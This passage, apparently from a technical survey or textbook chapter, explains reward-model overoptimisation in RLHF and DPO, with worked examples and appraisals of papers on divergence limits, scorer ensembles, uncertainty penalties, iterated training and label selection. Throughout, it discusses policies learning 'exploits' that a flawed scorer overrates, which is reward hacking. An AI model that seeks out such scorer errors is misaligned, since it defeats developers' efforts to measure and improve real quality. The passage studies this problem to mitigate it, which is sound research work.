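Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate scorer or any reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the tilted policy and solves it for the score:

r̂(y) = β · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · ln Z

Every policy therefore has an *implicit* score for each output, namely β times its log-ratio. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels the unknown Z, because only the difference between two scores matters. The loss for one comparison is

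−ln σ( β · [ ln( π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − ln( π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ) ] )

Minimising the DPO loss fits a reward model and produces the corresponding tilted policy in one step. To predict that people would choose the preferred response y_w over the rejected response y_l 88% of the time, training has to raise the probability of y_w relative to y_l by a factor of e^(2/β), compared with the reference policy. That factor is about 55 at β = 0.5 and about 485 million at β = 0.1.

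The loss for a comparison depends only on how the ratio between the probabilities of y_w and y_l changes, so different policies can have the same loss. Suppose the reference policy gives y_w and y_l probabilities of 0.4 each and a third output 0.2. Moving to 0.64, 0.16 and 0.2 produces the same loss as moving to 0.08, 0.02 and 0.9. In the second case, the policy gives most of its probability to the third output, which appeared in no comparison.

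In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. If x is β times the bracketed difference, IPO minimises (x − 1)² and SLiC minimises max(0, 1 − x). DPO's loss for a single comparison keeps falling as x grows, whatever β is, whereas IPO's is lowest at x = 1.

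For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as lower values of β let the policy move further. With the loosest limits, the win rate peaked after only a quarter of the training data, then declined as the KL divergence continued to grow. This decline began before the model had seen any comparison twice, so repeated training on the same examples can't have caused it. IPO kept the KL divergence lower at the same β and over-optimised less.

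Model size had a strong effect. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further under the same settings and over-optimised almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly affected over-optimisation, but the conflict is only apparent, because they varied the policy while keeping a separate scorer fixed. In DPO the policy is also the scorer, so a larger policy means a larger scorer, and larger scorers withstood more optimisation in their experiments too.

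The 2022 law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with a typical error half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in √KL, the form of the 2022 best-of-n law, fitted about as well, so the data don't favour one law over the other.

Rafailov and colleagues also looked for warning signs, but the implicit scorer's accuracy on comparisons and the training loss both had almost no relationship with the win rate once they accounted for model size. Answer length predicted the implicit score better in smaller models and under tighter KL limits, which suggests that a constrained model relies more on simple features. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. All these results use GPT-4 as the judge, so any biases it has affect them.

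### Limits that give high scores less weight

The chi-squared penalty described earlier gives high scores less weight than a KL penalty does. As a limit on the policy, chi-squared is one case of a wider family. The *Rényi divergence* of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = ( 1/(α − 1) ) · ln Σ_y π_ref(y) · ( π(y)/π_ref(y) )^α

As α approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence, and at α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. It never decreases as α rises. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, show that the policy with the highest average score within a Rényi limit is

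π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · max(0, r̂(y) − t)^(1/(α−1))

Outputs that score below the threshold t get zero weight, and t depends on the limit. The table compares the weights for t = 0, scaled so that a score of 1 has a weight of 1. Its last column gives the quantity whose average under the reference policy must be finite for the formula to apply.

| Limit | Weights at scores 1, 2, 4 and 10 | Must have a finite average |
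|---|---|---|
| KL, with β = 1 | 1, 2.7, 20, 8,100 | exp(r̂) |
| Rényi, α = 1.5 | 1, 4, 16, 100 | \|r̂\|³ |
| Chi-squared (α = 2) | 1, 2, 4, 10 | r̂² |
| Rényi, α = 3 | 1, 1.4, 2, 3.2 | \|r̂\|^1.5 |

In the earlier example with ordinary outputs, good outputs and exploits, the best true reward with α = 3 is 0.97, barely above the 0.96 from chi-squared weights. Changing the divergence doesn't remove the need to choose how large the limit should be. If the limit is as large as −ln m, where m is the reference probability of the top-scoring outputs, the optimal policy produces only those outputs, as the tilted policy does when β approaches zero.

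Zhang and colleagues identify the case α = 2 with *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, in which Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) adapt direct training on preferences to a chi-squared penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies*, also propose a chi-squared limit, for scorers that correlate with the true reward among reference outputs. For such scorers a short calculation gives a guarantee about the *true* reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of any quantity f changes between π_ref and π by at most

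√( χ² · Var_ref(f) )

Now measure both rewards in standard deviations among reference outputs, and let their correlation be ρ > 0. The score is then ρ times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − ρ², and applying the inequality to the remainder gives

gain in r ≥ ( gain in r̂ − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ) / ρ

The bound requires both rewards to have finite variance among reference outputs, but it lets the errors depend on quality in any way. In the example with exploits, ρ is 0.95 and the best chi-squared policy has a χ² of 9.1. The bound guarantees this policy a true reward of at least 0.76, and the actual value is 0.96. The tilted policy at β = 0.2 has a χ² of about 343 and a true reward of −0.19, and the bound guarantees no improvement for it.

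Chi-squared is also large for the policies that defeat a KL limit when scores have heavy tails. One of those policies raised a one-in-a-billion event to 1% of outputs with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, but its χ² is about 100,000. Best-of-n has a much smaller χ² because it never multiplies an output's probability by more than n. A formula in Zhang and colleagues' paper implies that its χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is 31 for n = 64. A tilted policy with normally distributed scores and the same KL divergence as best-of-64, 3.17 nats, has a χ² of about 570.

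The guarantee is useful only for small changes to the policy. Because ln(1 + χ²) is at least as large as the KL divergence, a policy 10 nats from its reference has a χ² of at least 22,000. With ρ = 0.95, the error term in the bound is then at least 46 standard deviations, far more than any likely gain in score. Chi-squared is also hard to estimate from samples, since a few outputs with very large probability ratios can dominate it.

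Zhang and colleagues prove a different guarantee for Rényi limits. Suppose the probability of a score more than x from the average falls at least as fast as exp(−(x/K)^θ), up to a constant factor, for some positive K and θ. Then the proxy reward of any policy within a Rényi limit of ε exceeds the reference average by at most a constant times (ε + c)^(1/θ), plus another constant, where c depends on α and θ. This guarantee allows heavier tails than a KL guarantee can, but not power laws. Because it bounds only the *proxy* reward, it rules out unlimited inflation of the score but doesn't imply that outputs improve.

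Their experiments do measure something closer to quality, using a stronger scorer as the gold model. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against a 0.5-billion scorer. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. Under a KL penalty the gold reward rose and then collapsed, while under Rényi penalties with α from 2 to 10 it typically rose and levelled off. All runs used β = 1. For α ≥ 2, a Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the same β restrains the policy more tightly, and some of the Rényi penalties' advantage may come from weaker optimisation.

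A second experiment obtained extreme scores from an 8-billion-parameter scorer without altering its outputs. The policy searched for token sequences that this scorer rated highly, and the scorer received them without the prompt. A second scorer rated the decoded text. With a KL penalty, the second scorer's ratings rose and then fell while the first scorer's kept climbing. With Rényi penalties at α = 2 and α = 4, the second scorer's ratings levelled off. Few developers would train a chatbot this way, but the experiment shows that an ordinary scorer can produce heavy tails when a policy searches for highly rated sequences.

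### The scorer's mistakes remain

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) argues that divergence limits suppress potentially valuable improvement and hide the question of what the objective should be. Its method changes the reward signal instead, because a limit only restricts how strongly training optimises the same proxy.

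The formulas support them, because under every limit above, an output's probability depends only on its reference probability and its score. An exploit and an excellent answer with the same reference probability and score will always be equally common, and if the exploit scores higher, optimisation will favour it at every setting. Suppose exploits in the earlier example were as common as good outputs, at 5% each. The average true reward of the reference policy would be zero, and any optimisation against that scorer would make the average negative. A strict limit would keep the loss small, but the developer would have to correct the exploits' scores to gain anything.

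## Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

An exploit gets a high score because of an error in the reward model, and a second reward model might not share that error. An *ensemble* is a set of reward models that all score each output. When their scores differ, a developer can lower the output's score before optimisation makes that output common.

### Why scorers disagree

Many scoring functions fit the same set of human comparisons. They give similar scores to outputs like those in the comparisons but can give quite different scores to unusual ones. The function a training run finds depends partly on chance factors such as the random starting weights. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) calls this *underspecification* and measures its effects.

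They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each version five times as a scorer, giving 25 scorers for each size and task. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest scorers (3 billion parameters) averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two scorers from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time. Each scorer also rated its own choices more highly than the other scorers did. The difference was largest between scorers from different pretraining runs, and it didn't disappear in larger models. Reinforcement learning reduced agreement further, especially under a weak KL penalty.

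If two scorers on the same scale differ by three points, at least one is wrong by 1.5 points or more. If they agree, they may still both be wrong in the same way.

### Three ways to combine scores

Let r̂₁ to r̂_k be the scores that k scorers give an output, and let m be their mean. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Thomas Coste and colleagues, compares three rules for combining them:

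- the mean, m;
- the minimum, or *worst-case optimisation*;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, m − w · (1/k) · Σᵢ (r̂ᵢ − m)², or *uncertainty-weighted optimisation*.

The table applies them to four invented outputs, with w = 0.5.

| Output | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit that fools one scorer | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.68 |
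| Excellent answer that one scorer underrates | 3, 3, 3, 3, 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.68 |
| Exploit that fools every scorer | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean still ranks the first exploit above the ordinary answer, because a single large error can outweigh four accurate scores. The minimum rejects that exploit but also the excellent answer. The variance penalty ranks the first three outputs correctly. All three rules choose the last output, which is the worst possible result.

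The minimum and the variance also require the scorers to share a zero point, which comparison data don't determine. If one scorer rates every answer to a prompt ten points lower than the others, the minimum is always that scorer's rating, and the other four have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero.

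### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion. Their main ensemble had five reward models of 44 million parameters each, all trained from the same pretrained model on the same comparisons, but with different random seeds for the final scoring layer and the data order. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

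They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. With clean labels, all three rules ended with a gold reward up to about 30% higher than the average for single scorers. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75%. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation in either case, but the mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy.

With PPO and no KL penalty, maximising the minimum score and penalising variance each reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss of gold reward. A single scorer needed β = 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. The scorers' disagreement about the policy's outputs grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised the mean score under noisy labels, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty. This is good evidence that maximising the mean pushes the policy towards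 outputs that some of the scorers overrate.

The 75% figure somewhat overstates the benefit of ensembles because it compares gold rewards at the end of the run, after over-optimisation had already hurt the single scorers. A developer who stopped a single scorer at its best n would have lost less.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For a third, writing news summaries that agreed with the source, the scores came from models trained to detect factual inconsistency. They compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a *pretrain ensemble* each came from a different pretraining run, while those of a *finetune ensemble* shared one run and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. Pretrain ensembles generalised better than finetune ensembles, and both did better than single scorers. Taking the minimum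 of the members' scores did worse than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus one standard deviation.

Neither kind of ensemble eliminated over-optimisation. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, and policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. The ensembles missed these faults because all their members made similar errors.

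The two papers reach different conclusions partly because their labels differ. Coste and colleagues took their labels from the gold model that later scored the results, and added random errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used labels from human raters, who have consistent biases, such as a preference for length, that every scorer trained on their choices can learn. Their paper is therefore the better guide to real training, although it has a related weakness. Its main evaluator was a larger T5 scorer trained on the same data as the ensemble, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. For this reason, they also used PaLM 2, a separate language model, as a judge.

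Training and running five scorers takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead puts three scoring layers on top of one shared model. With a 1.3-billion-parameter scorer and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, PPO reached a gold reward similar to that from a finetune-style ensemble of three separate scorers. But scorers that share nearly all their weights will probably share many of their errors.

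### Errors that scorers share

A formula shows how much shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose each of k scorers has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the mean error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

[ k · σ² + k(k − 1) · ρσ² ] / k² = σ² · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/k )

Adding scorers shrinks only the second term. With ρ = 0.5 and k = 5, the variance is σ² · (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.6σ², compared with 0.2σ² for five independent scorers. The five correlated scorers therefore reduce the variance only as much as 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent ones would. Even an unlimited number of scorers with ρ = 0.5 would reduce it only to 0.5σ², the same as two independent scorers.

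The table shows the gain in true reward when the policy tilts towards the ensemble's mean score with a KL budget of 2 nats. As in the earlier case, the noise is independent and normal, and the standard deviation is 1 for the true reward and 2 for each scorer's noise.

| Scorers | Error variance of the mean | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 0.89 |
| Five, ρ = 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.08 |
| Unlimited, ρ = 0.5 | 2 | 1.15 |
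| Five, ρ = 0 | 0.8 | 1.49 |
| One perfect scorer | 0 | 2 |

Making five scorers independent helps far more than adding any number of correlated ones. This is consistent with the advantage of pretrain ensembles, whose members have less in common.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, extend the analysis to disagreement. On average, the variance of the scores within an ensemble is

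σ² · (1 − ρ) · (k − 1)/k

The expected disagreement between the scorers and the error variance of their mean add up to σ². Disagreement therefore measures the part of the error that averaging removes. With five scorers and ρ = 0.5, the disagreement is 0.4σ² and the error variance of the mean is 0.6σ². With ρ = 0.9, they are 0.08σ² and 0.92σ². The second ensemble would look much more certain, although its mean is less accurate.

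They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If h is any function of the output that averages zero, adding h to the true reward and subtracting it from every scorer's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Without outside evidence about quality, a developer can't tell whether five scorers rate long answers highly because long answers are better or because all five have the same bias.

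If the gold model used to measure errors has independent noise, that noise enters every scorer's measured error equally and looks like a shared error. Two gold measures with independent noise solve this, because the noise cancels in the covariance between the two sets of measured errors. Real measures may not meet this condition. Two held-out judges from different model families, for example, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

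For best-of-n, Afrin and Shihab bound how much the ensemble's mean overrates the output it selects. If the errors have sub-Gaussian tails with variance parameter v, and no constant error affects the whole prompt, the expected overrating is at most

√( 2v · ln n )

At n = 64, the bound is 2.9σ for one scorer, with v = σ², and 2.2σ for five scorers, with v = 0.6σ². It reaches 2.9σ at n = 1,024 for five scorers and at n = 4,096 for an unlimited number with ρ = 0.5. The bound doesn't predict a turning point. The expected loss in true reward, relative to the best of the n outputs, is at most twice the bound.

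Their test on real models is less informative. Five judges rated 32 answers to each of 320 GSM8K problems. On the 120 held-out problems, choosing the answer with the highest mean score was correct 10.0% of the time. Choosing by the minimum score, the variance penalty or a rule that weighted judges by their error covariances was correct 10.8% of the time, a difference of one problem. Choosing by the best single judge was correct 7.5% of the time. Compared with the average result from a single judge, using all five improved accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8, and reduced the overrating more clearly.

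The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems on a typical attempt. A perfect judge would have found a correct answer to about 37% of the test problems, and all the rules missed most of those correct answers. The experiment is evidence that ensembling helps slightly, but it can't establish that the simple mean is as good as the other rules.

### A penalty that depends on the temperature

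Coste and colleagues chose the coefficient w by trying several values. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one from β. They replace the single score for an output with a probability distribution p over its possible true rewards. An imagined adversary then chooses a worse distribution Q but pays β points for each nat of KL divergence from p. The output's score becomes the lowest total the adversary can reach:

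min over Q of [ average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p) ]

This is the objective that led to the tilted policy, with the sign of the reward reversed. The adversary's best choice multiplies p(r) by exp(−r/β) and renormalises, and the resulting score is

−β · ln E[ exp(−r/β) ]

where the average is under p. Suppose p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². For any number t, the average of exp(t · r) is then exp(tμ + t²σ²/2). Setting t = −1/β gives

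E[ exp(−r/β) ] = exp( −μ/β + σ²/(2β²) )

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β leaves

μ − σ²/(2β)

The penalty grows as β falls: with σ = 1, it is 0.5 points at β = 1 and 2 points at β = 0.25. Suppose one output is known to be worth 1, while another has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Their scores are equal at β = 0.5, and the uncertain output scores higher only above that temperature. The policy then divides these scores by β again, so halving β doubles the effect of μ on an output's log-probability but quadruples the effect of its uncertainty.

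As β grows, the adversary can make hardly any change and the score approaches the mean of the scorers' ratings. As β approaches zero, the score approaches the lowest rating. The variance rule with w = 1/(2β) is exact only when the ratings are normally distributed. For the ratings 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0 in the earlier table, the exact score at β = 0.25 is 0.40, while the variance rule gives −0.48, which is below all five ratings.

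The coefficient 1/(2β) also follows from the earlier result that normal errors with variance τ² give an output an average bonus of λτ²/2 points, which a penalty of τ²/(2β) cancels exactly. In the earlier example where poor outputs had noisier scores than good ones, the average true reward fell to 0.002 at β = 1/3. The temperature-dependent penalty would raise it to 0.95. Fixing w at 0.5, which is right for β = 1, would raise it only to 0.05, so a coefficient that works at one temperature can fail at a lower one.

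This calculation assumes the developer knows each output's error variance. Hahami and colleagues note that an estimate from five scorers is typically off by about 71%, and an ensemble can't measure errors that all its scorers share. They still recommend the normal formula as a default for small ensembles, because other features of the distribution are even harder to estimate.

Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, and their formula's coefficient looks far too large for some published experiments. Coste and colleagues' successful PPO runs used β = 0.01, for which the formula gives w = 50, but they used w = 0.1 when they tracked disagreement during PPO. The gap probably arises because PPO runs usually stop at a pressure well below 1/β. Hahami and colleagues also say that the β in the adversary's cost needn't equal the KL coefficient, and that they make them equal for simplicity.

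The same mathematics has an optimistic counterpart. In the Bayesian reading of the tilted policy, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence for an output. If r is uncertain, one averages this evidence over p, and the score becomes

β · ln E[ exp(r/β) ] = μ + σ²/(2β)

for a normal distribution. Uncertainty now raises the score by as much as it lowered it before. In the example with two outputs, the uncertain one would score 3 at β = 0.5, while the certain one stays at 1. As β falls, the score approaches the highest value that p allows, so a policy trained this way would seek out the outputs that the scorers understand least. Optimism makes more sense for deciding which outputs people should label next.

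If p is correct, neither adjustment is needed to maximise the expected true reward minus the KL penalty. That objective depends on an output's reward only through its average, so the developer should use μ. Pessimism helps when μ comes from an uncorrected score that is more likely to be too high after strong selection. It protects against that error, but it sacrifices some reward when p is correct.

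### A caution score for best-of-n

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty with only one scorer. They train a small network to predict the scorer's internal representation of typical responses. The network predicts poorly when a response is unlike its training examples, so they subtract a multiple of its squared prediction error from the score. This penalty adjusts the score of each response, whereas the pessimistic sampling method described earlier limits how far the distribution of outputs can move.

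They sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the prediction network only on GSM8K responses, so the other two benchmarks, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, tested it on unfamiliar questions. The table gives accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
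| Penalty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Scorer and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination prevented most of the decline and beat the scorer's own best result by 3.3 points. The text describes accuracy as rising steadily with n, but the table shows a small fall from the peak. On the two harder benchmarks, the best method ignored the scorer. This suggests that the scorer was useless or harmful there and that choosing a typical response was safer, but it doesn't show that the penalty corrected the scorer's mistakes.

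Part of the improvement may come from formatting. In the paper's main example, the scorer alone chose a long, wrong answer that omitted the required format, while adding the penalty led to a short, correct answer that followed it. Typical answers usually have the right format, but the penalty would also lower the score of an unusual correct solution and would miss an exploit that resembled a typical answer. A larger prediction network reproduced the scorer's representations more accurately but gave lower final accuracy, probably because it also predicted unfamiliar responses well. The paper's proof that the method improves on best-of-n covers only an idealised setting with linear rewards. The experiments use one generator and mostly one scorer, and how well the method works for open-ended writing is unknown.

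### An ensemble of DPO policies

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, use the implicit scores of DPO policies to build an ensemble called PEPO. They split the comparisons into separate subsets, train one policy on each with a slightly more conservative version of DPO's loss, and take the minimum of the implicit scores. Since an implicit score is β times the log-ratio between a policy and π_ref, tilting π_ref by the minimum gives

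π(y) ∝ minimum over i of πᵢ(y)

apart from a correction that gives the implicit scores a common zero. Suppose a good answer has a probability of 0.45 under both of two policies. The first policy gives exploit X a probability of 0.50 and exploit Y 0.05, while the second does the reverse. The minima are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and after renormalising, the good answer has a probability of 82%. Averaging the two policies would leave it at 45%.

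To sample from this distribution, one draws an answer from any member and accepts it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that member's probability. In the example, 55% of draws would pass. Generation is slower when the members disagree, because fewer answers pass.

Barla and colleagues prove that the resulting policy approaches the performance of any policy whose outputs the comparison data cover well. The data don't have to cover every policy's outputs. The developer also doesn't need to know which distribution produced the responses, which is useful because developers often train on responses from other companies' models. However, the proof covers only a finite table of prompts and responses, and the error bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers, so the bound is useless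 for text. By the theorem's formula, even answers that short would require more than 750 ensemble members.

The experiments mostly used two or three members and usually combined them one token at a time, which is faster but isn't the method in the proof. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, ordinary DPO improved for a few epochs and then declined, while PEPO's win rate levelled off. At its best epoch, PEPO beat the initial Llama model 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% for a DPO variant with a chi-squared penalty and 69.7% for DPO combined with supervised fine-tuning. For Mistral, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. The standard errors were between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so these are real differences on this benchmark, and they show that agreement between policies is a useful signal. The theorem doesn't explain why two or three members were enough. Using too many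 members worsened the results for two of the models because each member was trained on less data.

### A claim that conservative training backfires

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that conservative training can increase reward hacking later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three values of β, then continued with reinforcement learning against the mean of three smaller scorers. They measured reward hacking by the area between the proxy reward and GSM8K accuracy during periods when the proxy was higher. This area was 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1.00 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

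This is weak evidence. The paper reports no repeated runs, and three values would fall in rising order one time in six by chance. The second stage's KL penalty coefficient also increased with the first stage's β, so the experiment changed two things at once. The measure is also unreliable because it divides the proxy reward by its starting value. The zero of a learned score is arbitrary, so the starting value can be close to zero, which makes the ratio enormous. At one point the gap reached about −3 million.

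The proposed explanation has problems too. Sahoo and colleagues say that a high β makes the policy less varied, but they conclude in their proof that its entropy, a measure of variety, rises with β. Neither claim holds in general. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, the entropy is 0.36 nats for the reference policy, 1.08 nats at β = 1, and approaches zero as β does. The three trained policies had almost the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82, so entropy could hardly account for a nearly fivefold difference in damage.

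Even a stronger result would be little evidence about pessimistic scoring. The conservatism in this experiment was a KL limit during the first stage, and the second stage maximised the plain mean of the scorers without penalising their disagreement.

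## Correcting the scorer where the optimised policy goes

When scorers share an error, comparing them won't reveal it, so correcting it takes new judgements of quality. Dandapanthula and colleagues note that people often collect these judgements on outputs from the current model, before the next optimisation begins. Such labels mostly confirm scores that were already right. In the earlier example with exploits, a person labelling reference outputs one at a time would need 1,000 on average to find the first exploit. Tilting the policy makes exploits more common, which makes them more harmful but also easier to find, so the person would need only about eight outputs from the tilted policy at λ = 3 and fewer than two at λ = 5.

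### Iterated training

Developers usually correct the scorer with *iterated RLHF*. They optimise a policy, collect comparisons on its outputs, train a new scorer and optimise again.

Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If one run covers a distance d = √KL, its gold reward is d · (a − b · ln d). If k rounds cover d/k each, with a fresh scorer every time, the total is

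k · (d/k) · ( a − b · ln(d/k) ) = d · (a − b · ln d) + b · d · ln k

so splitting the run adds b · d · ln k. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. With normally distributed scores, the distances add up exactly if every round tilts by the same scorer. When successive scorers disagree, the steps partly point in different directions and the total distance is shorter.

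For a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single run peaks at 7.4 nats with a gold reward of 1.36. The formula predicts that covering the same distance in four rounds would raise that to 3.24, but it can't hold for many rounds. If the gold reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the square-root bound limits the gain of any policy 7.4 nats from its reference to 3.84, and the formula exceeds this at seven rounds. The benefit comes from restarting each round on the steep first part of the curve, where the fitted formula is least accurate. Gao and colleagues say the estimate holds only up to some maximum number of rounds.

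*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four rounds of RLHF, collecting preferences on 1,000 instructions in each. The policy had 410 million parameters, the scorers had 70 million and 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had drifted more than about 200 nats. When later rounds restarted from the reference policy, the gold reward stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed from round to round, but improvement slowed after the third and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

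Training each new scorer on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. By the fourth round, however, the pooled scorer had four times as much data as the first, so its advantage doesn't show how much the source of the labels mattered. The variant that used only the newest 1,000 comparisons and restarted from the reference policy is a better test, because it had the same number of labels as the first round but more relevant ones. It also improved substantially on the first round, though it ran with four random seeds and the other variants ran with eight.

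Restarting mattered a great deal, because policies that continued from the previous round's weights over-optimised again in the second round. Their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth round, and by then their outputs varied too little for a better scorer to help much. Starting from a point between the previous round's starting and final weights gave steady improvement, but it didn't rescue runs that had already over-optimised badly.

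This casts some doubt on the 2022 estimate, which assumes that each round continues from the last. It isn't a direct test, though, because the estimate divides one distance into short steps, while these rounds each ran for 6,000 updates and often went well past the peak.

### Envelope sampling

Iterated training labels whatever the latest policy produces. Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which outputs a developer should label if there is only one chance to correct the scorer. Their procedure has three steps:

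1. Draw n outputs from some distribution ρ and obtain their true rewards.
2. Use these labels to turn the scorer r̂ into a corrected scorer r̃.
3. Optimise the reference policy against r̃ at pressure λ.

They apply the KL-penalised objective to the true reward and measure regret as the amount by which the policy tilted by r̃ falls short of the policy tilted by the true reward. They prove that

regret ≤ (λ/2) · coverage · Var_ρ(r − r̃)

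(They write β for the pressure, so their formula begins with β/2.) The variance, called the *recalibration error*, measures how far the corrected scorer still differs from the true reward on the kind of outputs people labelled. Coverage here means the largest value of π(y)/ρ(y) over all outputs y, where π can be the policy tilted by r̃, by r or by any weighted average of the two.

The proof starts from the earlier identity for J, which makes the regret equal to β · KL(π_r̃ ‖ π_r). Each policy's subscript is the reward that tilts it. If we move gradually from r̃ to r, the variance identities show that this divergence is λ² times a weighted integral of Var(r − r̃) along the path, with weights that total ½. At every point on the path, the variance is at most the coverage times the variance under ρ.

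In the example with exploits, the uncorrected scorer's error has a variance of only 0.009 among reference outputs. But at λ = 5 the tilted policy produces exploits 586 times as often as the reference policy. With labels from the reference policy, the upper bound on regret is therefore 13 points, although the actual regret is 1.6.

More labels can reduce the recalibration error, but the choice of ρ determines the coverage. Nobody knows the true reward in advance, so Dandapanthula and colleagues consider a set of plausible rewards, each with its own tilted policy. For each output, they take the highest probability that any of these policies gives it, then divide by the sum of these maxima to get a distribution called the *envelope*. By Yuri Shtarkov's 1987 theorem, no choice of ρ has a smaller worst-case coverage than the envelope.

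Suppose there are only two plausible policies, which give three outputs probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, 0.8, 0.1. The larger probability for each output is 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, and dividing these by their total of 1.7 gives an envelope of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. No output is more than 1.7 times as likely under either policy as under the envelope. If people labelled outputs from the first policy instead of the envelope, the second output would be eight times as likely under the second policy as under the one that produced the labelled outputs.

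For the plausible rewards, they take every function r̂ + u whose adjustment u has a variance of at most M² under the policy optimised against r̂ and a range of at most S. An output to which that policy gives probability s then has a maximum of

s / ( s + (1 − s) · exp(−λσ) ), where σ = min{ M/√(s(1 − s)), S }

The adjustment that reaches this maximum adds σ only to that output's score. The formula depends on the true reward only through M and S. A language model can calculate s for any text it writes.

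To sample from the envelope, one draws an output from the optimised policy and accepts it with probability

exp(−λS) / ( s + (1 − s) · exp(−λσ) )

Suppose the optimised policy produces two outputs with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, exp(−λS) is 0.1, and M is large enough not to matter. The sampler accepts the common output 11% of the time and the rare one 53% of the time. This raises the rare output's share from 10% to 35%, but takes about 6.6 draws for each accepted output. In some of the paper's simulations, rejection sampling needed between 240,000 and 13 million draws for each accepted output. Fine-tuning on a bonus for rare outputs avoids these repeated draws, but Dandapanthula and colleagues have demonstrated it only for small sets of outputs that a computer can list in full.

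The theory assumes that both the true reward and the corrected scorer belong to the plausible set, which, according to the paper, "typically cannot be verified". The assumption does not cover exploits that the scorer overrates by more than S, and those errors are the most dangerous.

### How many labels rare errors require

The paper's model with one good output and a set of overrated bad ones, described earlier, shows how much the choice of which outputs to label can matter. Suppose K bad outputs share a total probability of ε equally under the reference policy. Each label corrects only the score of the output it is given to, so the developer has to find every bad output.

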